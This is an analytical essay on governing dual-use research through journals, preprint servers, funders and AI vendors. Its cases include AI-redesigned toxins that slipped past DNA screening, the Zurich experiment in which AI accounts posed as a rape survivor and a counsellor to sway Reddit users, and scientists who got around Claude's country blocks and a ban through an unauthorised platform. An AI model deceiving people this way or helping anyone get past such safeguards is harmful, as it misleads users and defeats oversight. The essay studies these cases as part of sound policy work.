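In 2011 two teams altered H5N1, a bird-flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. NIH had funded the research. Before either journal published, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

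According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, so the experiments gave health officials a valuable warning of a possible pandemic. But the details would help others make such a virus. On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods. It had never recommended this before. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that some scientists accused the board of trying to limit academic communication.

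The editors were willing to consider redaction only if there was a way to get the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). A laboratory that monitors bird flu, for example, might want to know which mutations to look for. The government began looking for a secure way to share the details but had not found one by March 2012. Participants at an international meeting in February had already concluded the idea was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Many of the obstacles were legal. NSABB also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health and would therefore cooperate less on flu.

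The board reversed its advice in March, partly because the evidence had changed. One of the authors had explained that the airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. A majority of members concluded that the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some corrections. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm in the near future, while health officials would take longer to benefit from it. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

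The evidence changed while the government was still looking for a way to share the details, so nobody can tell whether redaction would have lasted if it had found one. But the editors would not accept redaction without a way to share the details, and the government could not set one up in the few months that the two papers were waiting. Board members who disagreed about Fouchier's paper still agreed that there was a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results.

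Critics also objected to the timing. "The United States funded this research and then wanted to censor it," the law professor David Fidler complained in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board thought that researchers and officials should identify such dangers early in a project, well before there is a manuscript.

### Tiered access at *Science*

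In October 2025 *Science* published a paper with a custodian to control access to its sensitive details. Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleagues had used AI tools to redesign known toxins. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed almost all of the redesigned versions. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of these versions would be toxic.

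According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an official from the US National Security Council saw the early results at a workshop in October 2023 and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute them. The team then worked confidentially with DNA suppliers and others for ten months to improve the screening, and published only after the improvements were in wide use. The team borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until there is a fix. NSABB had similarly written in 2012 that it might be right to delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were available.

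*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he was trying to stop bad actors from reproducing it. The same objection would apply to almost any redacted paper, since scientists check one another's work partly by repeating it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement that *Science* accepted. The non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how much harm they could do. Researchers apply to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. IBBIS can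 release material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

This is a clear improvement on 2012, because the journal and the authors had a working system before the paper came out. The authors do not choose who gets the material, so they can't easily favour their friends or shut out critics. But independent researchers may struggle to qualify, as they may under the safe-harbor proposals for testing AI models. The committee could also approve the wrong person, and one leak would end the containment. It is unclear how many people have applied or how many the committee has turned away.

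As far as Microsoft knew, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before *Science* did, and none seems to have made a comparable public arrangement since. One reason may be that few university groups could afford to endow a custodian. The toxin team also had a suitable non-profit to turn to. The group with the network agent would need a custodian that could tell a hospital's security staff from criminals posing as them, and AI publishing has no established body to do that.

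### Cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers, who study the codes that keep messages and payments secret, reached an arrangement with the US government three decades before the bird-flu dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and it feared that academic papers would make both jobs harder. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. After protests, the government lifted the order in June 1978.

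In 1980 a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel began looking for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for review by a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or do what the NSA asked.

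Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan, partly because he thought a voluntary system could become the first step towards a compulsory one. An advisory committee at the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the research, also opposed it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, the committee called the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's task of supporting basic research.

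By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a respectable number. However, Pierce (1984) argues in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the system had failed because researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both assessments could be partly right, because a few cooperative institutions may have supplied many of the 46 papers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography research.

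The system lasted at least until the end of the decade. In 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). The same article describes a dispute over a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on fast encryption software. Xerox officials said the NSA had asked the company not to publish it, though the agency had no record of a review. Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them passed the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed the restriction, and Gilmore sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue.

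A voluntary request fails if one person with a copy ignores it. Cryptography was also an unusually easy field to monitor. Wallerstein notes that it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and that the NSA understood the subject well enough to judge their papers. Few papers concerned the agency. AI conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions, and no agency has comparable expertise across all of them.

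### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026

In 1982 the NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would get through the voluntary system. In 2026 the agency learned of such a breakthrough before the public did. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government.

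The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The US government's newer standards, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

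Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The difference between July and December is consistent with a sensible rule of publishing an attack in full only if nobody depends on what it breaks.

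No journal or conference took part in the December decision. Under the 1981 arrangement, the NSA had to persuade authors who wanted to publish and could do so even if it objected. In 2026 each company controlled both the researchers' findings and the model that had produced them, so it could keep the details secret more effectively than any journal. But outsiders can't check the findings or judge whether the secrecy is justified. There is no equivalent of the five-member committee, most of whose members were chosen by the president's science adviser.

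The secrecy may not last long either. Rival laboratories now know there is something to find, and the joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Announcing the weaknesses was still reasonable, because companies need a reason to replace their encryption quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own replacement forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The toxin team could wait until most DNA suppliers had better software, but replacing encryption across the internet will take much longer, so the companies had to warn people before it was done.

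It is unclear how voluntary all this was. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause work on code-breaking, and that it was uncertain whether all of them had. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research, which could happen even if nobody published it. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had effectively stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

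According to the same sources, the NSA was considering much stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A compulsory first look would resemble the system that the study group rejected in the 1980s and that Davida feared would follow from a voluntary one.

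OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. The joint statement offers less support for pauses, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two positions are compatible if the government controls only who sees the results, but a pause on the research itself is harder to reconcile with Goldwasser's argument.

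### Papers that claim to read criminality or ethnicity from faces

Publishers have refused and retracted papers on face analysis, but often for poor science or missing consent rather than because the method was dangerous. In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced that its researchers had built software that could predict from a photograph, with 80 per cent accuracy, whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The paper was due to appear in a Springer Nature book series. More than 2,000 academics and others signed an open letter asking the publisher not to print it. Springer Nature replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review, so the letter may not have changed the outcome.

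In the same year the *Journal of Big Data*, another Springer Nature publication, retracted a paper that claimed to recognise criminals' faces with 97 per cent accuracy. The stated reason was that the authors had not sought ethics committee approval before using people's biometric data. That reason would not have applied to a team that published the same method with approval.

The Belgian engineer Yves Moreau has pressed publishers to retract papers that could help the Chinese authorities monitor minorities such as the Uyghurs. Wiley at first defended a 2018 paper on telling Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart, arguing that it was about a technology and not its application. Moreau had more success with papers on DNA. In February 2024 a Wiley genetics journal retracted 18 papers from China because of doubts about whether the people studied had given proper consent.

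There seems to be no overall count of refused or retracted papers on face analysis, and little evidence that the refusals and retractions stopped the work. A 2016 preprint by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, which claimed to infer criminality from 1,856 photographs of faces, remains on arXiv. In January 2021, seven months after Springer Nature rejected the Harrisburg paper, the publisher's journal *Scientific Reports* published a study that claimed to infer political orientation from faces. That study had a different author and concerned a different trait, so it does not show that the rejected researchers continued their work. Finding that out would require tracing their later work, as Nishi and colleagues did for papers flagged at ICLR.

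### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers sometimes give up a paper without any journal refusing it, as a team at the University of Zurich did. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The team did not tell users they were debating with AI. In some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and in others it tailored its arguments to personal details that a second model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. According to the team's draft paper, the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones at changing people's minds.

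The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then said it would make formal legal demands, and amid widespread anger the researchers decided not to publish. The main objection was that they had experimented on people without consent, and few critics asked them to keep the findings from propagandists.

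The decision to withhold the Zurich paper came too late to contain its findings, because the draft was already circulating and reporters had described its main result. Other research on AI persuasion was also still being published. In May 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study in which 900 people agreed to debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 was often more persuasive than the human when it was given some personal details about the participant. Withholding the Zurich paper may have discouraged secret experiments, but it did little to keep knowledge about AI persuasion from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

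### How preprints get ahead of the journals

A journal can contain a result only if it receives the paper before the public does. In AI, researchers often post a paper on arXiv before or while a conference or journal reviews it. If Horvitz's team had posted the full toxin study as a preprint in 2023, tiered access at *Science* would have been pointless two years later. Rejecting a paper that is already public can deny its authors credit, but it doesn't remove copies people have downloaded. Even when authors withdraw a paper from arXiv, earlier versions normally stay available.

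arXiv's moderators mainly check that a submission fits the server's subjects and meets basic scholarly standards. arXiv seems to have no dedicated panel that examines AI papers for dangerous uses. A clear, competent paper on a hacking agent would probably pass moderation more easily than a harmless paper with invented references.

In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. The cap wouldn't stop a group from publishing a dangerous result, which takes only one paper. It could help indirectly by giving moderators more time for each submission, but monthly submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

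Biology preprints get closer scrutiny. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) sets out the rules for the main servers in biology and medicine. Human experts screen possible dual-use research, including purely computational work that might help someone make a biological weapon. They sometimes decide a paper should wait until after peer review, which gives a journal the chance to restrict it first. Authors must be identifiable people affiliated with an organisation that can handle misconduct allegations, and they can appeal a rejection they think is mistaken.

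A similar rule at arXiv would give journals and conferences time to consider redaction or tiered access for the riskiest AI papers. Moderators would need specialists to identify those papers among more than 40,000 submissions a month, and the delay would annoy authors in a field where being first matters. Screening is easier for biology's servers because they have not yet had the surge in submissions that other archives face. The rule would largely not affect companies, since they can publish on their own websites, as Anthropic did when it published its two attacks in July.

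## Do funding conditions reach AI work?

A preprint server can delay the release of a dangerous result. Funders can intervene earlier, by refusing to pay for the experiment that would produce it. They do this through funding conditions, the duties a researcher accepts in return for a grant. The applicant usually first declares whether the project could cause harm. Reviewers read the declaration and may ask for changes, and the funder writes any promises into the terms of the award. The researcher must then report on progress and any new risks. Someone who breaks the terms can lose the rest of the money and, under the strictest rules, the right to apply for more.

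The declaration matters a lot because reviewers may not ask about a danger that nobody has mentioned. The university group could truthfully describe its network agent as a tool for protecting hospitals and leave out what a criminal could do with it. Prunkl and colleagues point out that applicants have little incentive to mention harm when funders' criteria refer only to public benefit and the needs of society. Funders can deal with this by punishing false declarations or by assuring applicants that they won't lose the grant for making an honest one. The US government relies mainly on punishment, while Britain's research councils rely more on reassurance.

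### How the US policy on dangerous biology works

The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that makes a virus, bacterium or toxin more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Examples include making a virus spread more easily, helping it resist a vaccine, and recreating an extinct one. An agency can still fund a project that only might have such a result, but an independent body must first review it to make sure it stays out of the banned category.

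Suppose a scientist wants to study how a bird-flu virus adapts to mammals. Before applying for federal money, the scientist must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist analyses the risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five qualified people at the university. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

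If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to avoid a banned result. It might also restrict access to the laboratory or require the scientist to warn journals before submitting a paper. The independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency. This body is independent of the applicant but not of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials.

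The university's committee checks the project at least once a year after the money arrives. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

A scientist who answers "no" at the start avoids most of this. Agency staff review the negative answers on proposals they are considering, and the independent body may audit up to 25 per cent of all negative answers each year, chosen at random. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few, although auditing the full 25 per cent would be a serious deterrent.

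A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could also lead to a fraud case.

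The policy has some influence over research the government does not fund. A university that receives federal life-sciences money must assess all its life-sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report any potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. However, the policy only encourages the university to stop privately funded work of this kind. The NIH guidelines of the 1970s went further and eventually bound all recombinant DNA research at a funded institution.

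Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, so it is too early to judge the policy by its penalties. The independent body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should eventually show how often it objects.

### The exemption for computational work

The policy largely exempts research done only on computers. Scientists may develop models and software and use them to "design novel forms of biological agents" without breaking the funding ban. But the policy applies if a grant proposal includes plans to make one of those designs in a laboratory.

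A team could train a model to predict which mutations would help a flu virus spread between people, publish the model along with its best predictions, and keep its federal grant. A team that proposed to build one of the predicted viruses would have to go through the review and might be refused.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody builds it, and a broad rule could burden thousands of biologists who use software for harmless work. But someone other than the designer may build the virus, perhaps in a laboratory that takes no federal money, and the design could be public by then.

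The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, which lists an "information hazard", meaning a risk that comes from knowledge itself, among the harms scientists should consider. A laboratory experiment can therefore raise concern partly because of what others might learn from it, while a computer study that teaches them something similar is exempt.

The exemption does not apply to work involving an "entity of concern". The term covers research in certain foreign countries, and research outside the United States by certain institutions or individuals. The government could therefore fund a virus-design model at an American university but not the same model at a laboratory in one of those countries. Excluding foreign partners may reduce the risk of theft, but it does not stop an American team from posting its model online for anyone to download.

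The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology. The administration chose this over prohibiting funding for biological research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The article also describes a June open letter in which OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others asked lawmakers to make DNA suppliers screen their online orders. Screening would matter more under a policy like this one, which mostly doesn't restrict the design stage and relies on catching dangerous designs when somebody tries to build them.

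The group with the network agent would not have to make a declaration, because its work is not life sciences research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could fill part of this gap. It directs the National Science Foundation (NSF) to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it reviews proposals in any field. Under the U.S. Code, these considerations should influence funding decisions where the NSF's director thinks it necessary. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks to society, including ways that others could use the research to cause harm, or state that they see none. In 2024, the NSF asked for public comment on how to put this into practice.

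The law gives the foundation a basis for asking about hacking agents as well as viruses. But it leaves a lot to the director's discretion, and asserting that there are no foreseeable risks would be an easy way to avoid scrutiny unless somebody checked.

### What British and private funders ask

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils, added a question about misuse to its application forms in 2026. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* explains that its biology and medical councils revised their rules because science had changed since 2015, particularly in engineering biology and AI. Applicants must explain how others could misuse their research and what they are doing to prevent it.

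The question appears on most UKRI applications, whatever the field, according to UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*. A British group planning a network agent would therefore see it, though the group could mark it as not relevant. UKRI asks applicants to consider the tools they develop as well as the results they plan to publish. That wording suits AI research because the tool is often the most dangerous thing a project produces.

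UKRI's detailed rules apply only to biology and medicine. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, gives several computational examples that the American policy would largely exempt. They include using AI to redesign the genes that make a microbe harmful, and giving unrestricted access to software that could enable risky research. Grant holders must tell UKRI if a risk increases or a new one appears. UKRI can ask for a formal risk assessment, make funding conditional on approval by a local safety committee, or add special conditions to the award.

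UKRI also promises that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions", provided the applicant has suitable safeguards. This should make applicants more willing to be honest. But the promise is hard to trust fully, because UKRI tells reviewers to consider whether risky work is justified and whether a safer approach would work. An applicant could reasonably expect an honest answer to bring extra questions, if not a refusal.

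UKRI leaves formal ethical approval to the organisations it funds, according to its position statement on ethical research. Its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) took a firmer line in older guidance, warning that it would not fund a project if it believed the applicants had overlooked ethical concerns.

Wellcome, a large British charity that funds health research, applies its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* to computational and AI work that could create biological risks. Researchers must describe the risks in their application, justify using a dangerous method when a safer one exists, seek independent advice, and report significant changes in risk to Wellcome. The charity will pay for safety training and, where an institution has nobody suitable, for staff to manage the risks. The policy contains no specific penalty, so any punishment would have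 to come from elsewhere, such as the grant agreement.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has a form written specifically for AI tools. The version dated February 2026 covers language models, models trained on biological data, and agents that combine them. Applicants rate their own tool from 1 to 4 on each of three questions:

- How much would it help an expert cause harm?
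- How far would it lower the barrier for someone without training?
- How much can it do without human guidance?

Applicants also weigh the benefits against the risks, describe their safeguards and justify any plan to make the tool fully open-source. For instance, an applicant whose model designs vaccine ingredients would have to consider whether an amateur could use it to design something harmful.

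CEPI's staff then decide whether to accept the project, ask for more information, add oversight or reject it. They can require an outside evaluation or restrict who may use the finished tool. These are the powers a funder would need to deal with dangerous AI. The main weakness is that applicants score themselves, and the form sets no score at which CEPI must reject a project.

CEPI was also one of the first three signatories of the International Bio Funders' Compact, with the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, launched the Compact in June 2024, according to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*. Signatories promise to review biological risks before awarding a grant and to check afterwards that researchers are following good practice. NTI's published text also describes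 inspections and clauses for suspending a grant, but only as examples of what signatories could do.

The Compact does not yet offer much help with AI. The first question in NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, published in 2026, is whether a project is entirely computational. If it is, the funder should use whatever other rules it has, because guidance for computational work is still being developed. A disclaimer also excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical organisms or sequences, which NTI plans to cover in a separate framework.

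| Rules | Purely computational AI work | Binding on researchers? | Consequences available |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | Mostly exempt | Yes, with federal life-sciences money | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
| UKRI | Covered by the general misuse question, with detailed rules only for biology | Yes, for applicants and grant holders | Extra conditions, or no award until concerns are resolved |
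| Wellcome | Covered if it could create biological risks | Yes, for grant holders | None specified in the policy |
| CEPI | Covered by a dedicated form | Yes, where CEPI requires the form | Rejection, outside evaluation, restricted access |
| Bio Funders' Compact | Left to each funder for now | No, it is a pledge by funders | Suspension or termination, as suggestions |

These rules show what funders can do, but not how often they do it. CEPI's form has a box marked "Rejected", for example, but the blank form doesn't show how many applicants CEPI has turned down. NIH's punishment of Martin Cline shows that a funder can act when it learns of a breach. The Compact suggests that signatories might share records of projects they decided not to fund. If they published even the number of those projects, outsiders could tell a strict funder from one that only asks questions.

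### Stanford's experience with AI grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which holds back grant money until a panel has reviewed a project, has published results from its reviews of AI research. In its first year, it covered 41 proposals to the university's institute for human-centred AI, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments for the applicants, who did not see the score.

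The panel asked all six of the large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and three had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects, so none lost funding because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues did not regard this as a failure, because they wanted the panel to coach researchers and recommend rejection only as a last resort.

Some researchers made substantial changes. One engineering team had proposed sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. A member of one project described a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, after which that project's researchers considered rebuilding their whole study around privacy. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised ethical issues that the applicants had not raised themselves.

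The panel was less demanding with a project on analysing satellite-style images of the Earth. The researchers acknowledged that an authoritarian state could use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. They promised to work only on sustainability, though this did not limit what others could do with the published model. The panel objected that naming a danger does little to prevent it and suggested further steps, but supported the grant without requiring an answer.

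Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent felt the review had influenced the design of their project. Because so few replied, this figure is uncertain, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37 per cent of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if it were compulsory.

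Interviews gave a more cautious picture. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed, and two of those described significant changes. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five thought it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher thought the review could have changed something, but had already collected the data the panel was worried about. That case gives some support for asking ethical questions early, since even a review at the funding stage came too late.

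The study has other limits besides its size. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review they were evaluating, though outsiders did the interviews. They didn't know how the researchers had thought about ethics before the review, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of it. Researchers who see ethics as a distraction may not be as enthusiastic.

The programme has since grown, and by November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The risk of deliberate misuse came up in 61 per cent of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80 per cent. The misuse figure counts any misuse the applicants or panel thought worth raising, from insurers denying claims to governments spying on people, so it does not mean that most of the projects were very dangerous.

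The researchers on one project wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in their statement, they realised that someone could use the software to find poisons. They offered to explain its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel for more help, and the ESR began developing a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

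This example is encouraging because the form helped researchers notice a danger and the panel did not accept their first answer. It also shows how much the process depends on cooperation, since the researchers sought the extra guidance voluntarily and a less conscientious team might have settled for a warning in the user manual.

Stanford still required the review in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. Monitoring after the award looks weaker. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to re-examine each project through its annual grant report, but the 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, and doesn't mention the ethical commitments. The panel may ask about them separately, but if it doesn't, a researcher could promise a safeguard to get the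 money and then drop it unnoticed.

### Restricting the data that could train dangerous models

Funders also pay for experiments that produce training data. A biological AI model learns patterns from DNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text. If its training data show which genetic changes make a virus spread faster or escape the immune system, the model might help someone design a more dangerous virus.

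*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, February 2026) calls for controls on the riskiest biological data. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Data that would do little to help a model cause harm would stay open, and controls would become stricter as the danger increased. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on newly created data, which nobody has yet had the chance to copy.

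More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of its authors, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post the data where "no one can track who downloads it". Some developers already voluntarily leave data on viruses out of their models, but Pannu complained that without expert guidance they have to guess which data are dangerous.

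The case for controlling the data itself became stronger in October. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute tested the effect of leaving selected data out of the training of protein models that anyone can download. It found that this safeguard was effective and selective but may not survive fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on extra data. If the missing data are freely available online, someone else may be able to put the knowledge back.

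Restrictions would do little about data that people have already downloaded. They could also slow honest work, such as a small laboratory's search for a vaccine, if approval took months. The danger of a dataset depends partly on what future models can do with it, so somebody would have to keep revising the levels. Pannu accepts that researchers are bad at predicting AI's abilities, but thinks this is a reason to prepare for the worst cases.

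Funders could adopt the idea without waiting for a law. They could require researchers who receive grants for experiments on dangerous viruses to classify their data and check who gets access to the riskiest part. CEPI's form already allows it to demand controlled access to data, and UKRI's policy treats sharing certain genetic sequences as a possible misuse risk. Such a condition would also affect companies that never apply for grants, since they too train models on data from publicly funded laboratories.

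### How much AI research depends on grants

Companies pay for the largest models themselves, out of sales and investment, so funding conditions have almost no direct influence on how those models are trained. The 2026 competition in Stanford's programme offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, or less than $1.9 million in total. A grant of that size could help a professor and two students study an existing model, but it would not pay for training a new frontier model. Even the $67 million that had passed through the review by late 2024 was spread over more than 160 proposals, an average of roughly $420,000 each.

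But a project with a small budget can still be unsafe. The university group could build its network agent cheaply by using a model that a company had already trained. Grants probably matter a good deal for such projects, because academics need to pay students and often have few other sources of money. How much risky work grants cover would depend on how many such projects are in universities rather than companies, and on how many academics could continue with a company's support instead.

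Funders have the most influence over specialised biological models. These are smaller and easier to train than the leading language models, and academic laboratories do much of the work on them. A condition on a public grant could require such a laboratory to test its model for dangerous abilities before release, or to limit access to vetted users. However, the American policy exempts most of this research.

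## Can model vendors tell dangerous research from legitimate research?

American funding rules mostly don't cover a biologist who designs a virus only on a computer. But if the biologist uses a commercial AI model, the vendor can examine every request. No other gatekeeper sees research in such detail as it happens. However, the vendor can't see the laboratory, the employer's plans or the reason for a question, and these often distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

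### From a blocked request to a banned account

Vendors set rules for research in their usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids work on biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize their lethality, transmissibility, virulence" or a few other properties. It also forbids finding or exploiting security holes "without authorization of the system owner", but allows security research on systems that customers own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use", including biological weapons, and the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property".

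These clauses require a company to establish different facts. Anthropic's biology clause depends on what the work would do to the virus or toxin, so a scientist who makes a virus more virulent to test a vaccine may well break it. OpenAI's biology clause depends on what the work is for. In cybersecurity, both companies mainly need to know whether the target's owner has agreed, but a request from the university group with the network agent would look the same whether or not the hospital had consented.

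Enforcement usually begins with a classifier. When it detects a forbidden topic, the vendor can refuse to answer, give a safer answer or switch to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that an ordinary user who asks for code to exploit a published security flaw gets either a warning or an offer of defensive help, such as a program that checks for the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which knows less about biology.

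Vendors also monitor accounts over time, because a series of requests can be worrying even if each one looks harmless. Staff can then investigate the account and decide whether its owner has broken the rules. Under its policy, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, suspend them or ban them permanently. A blocked request does not by itself count as a violation.

### Five biology cases at Anthropic

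Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biology that could have helped a weapons programme. The users had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and escape the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines, and the applicants appeared to be civilians. But they planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. The company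 found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. It banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research.

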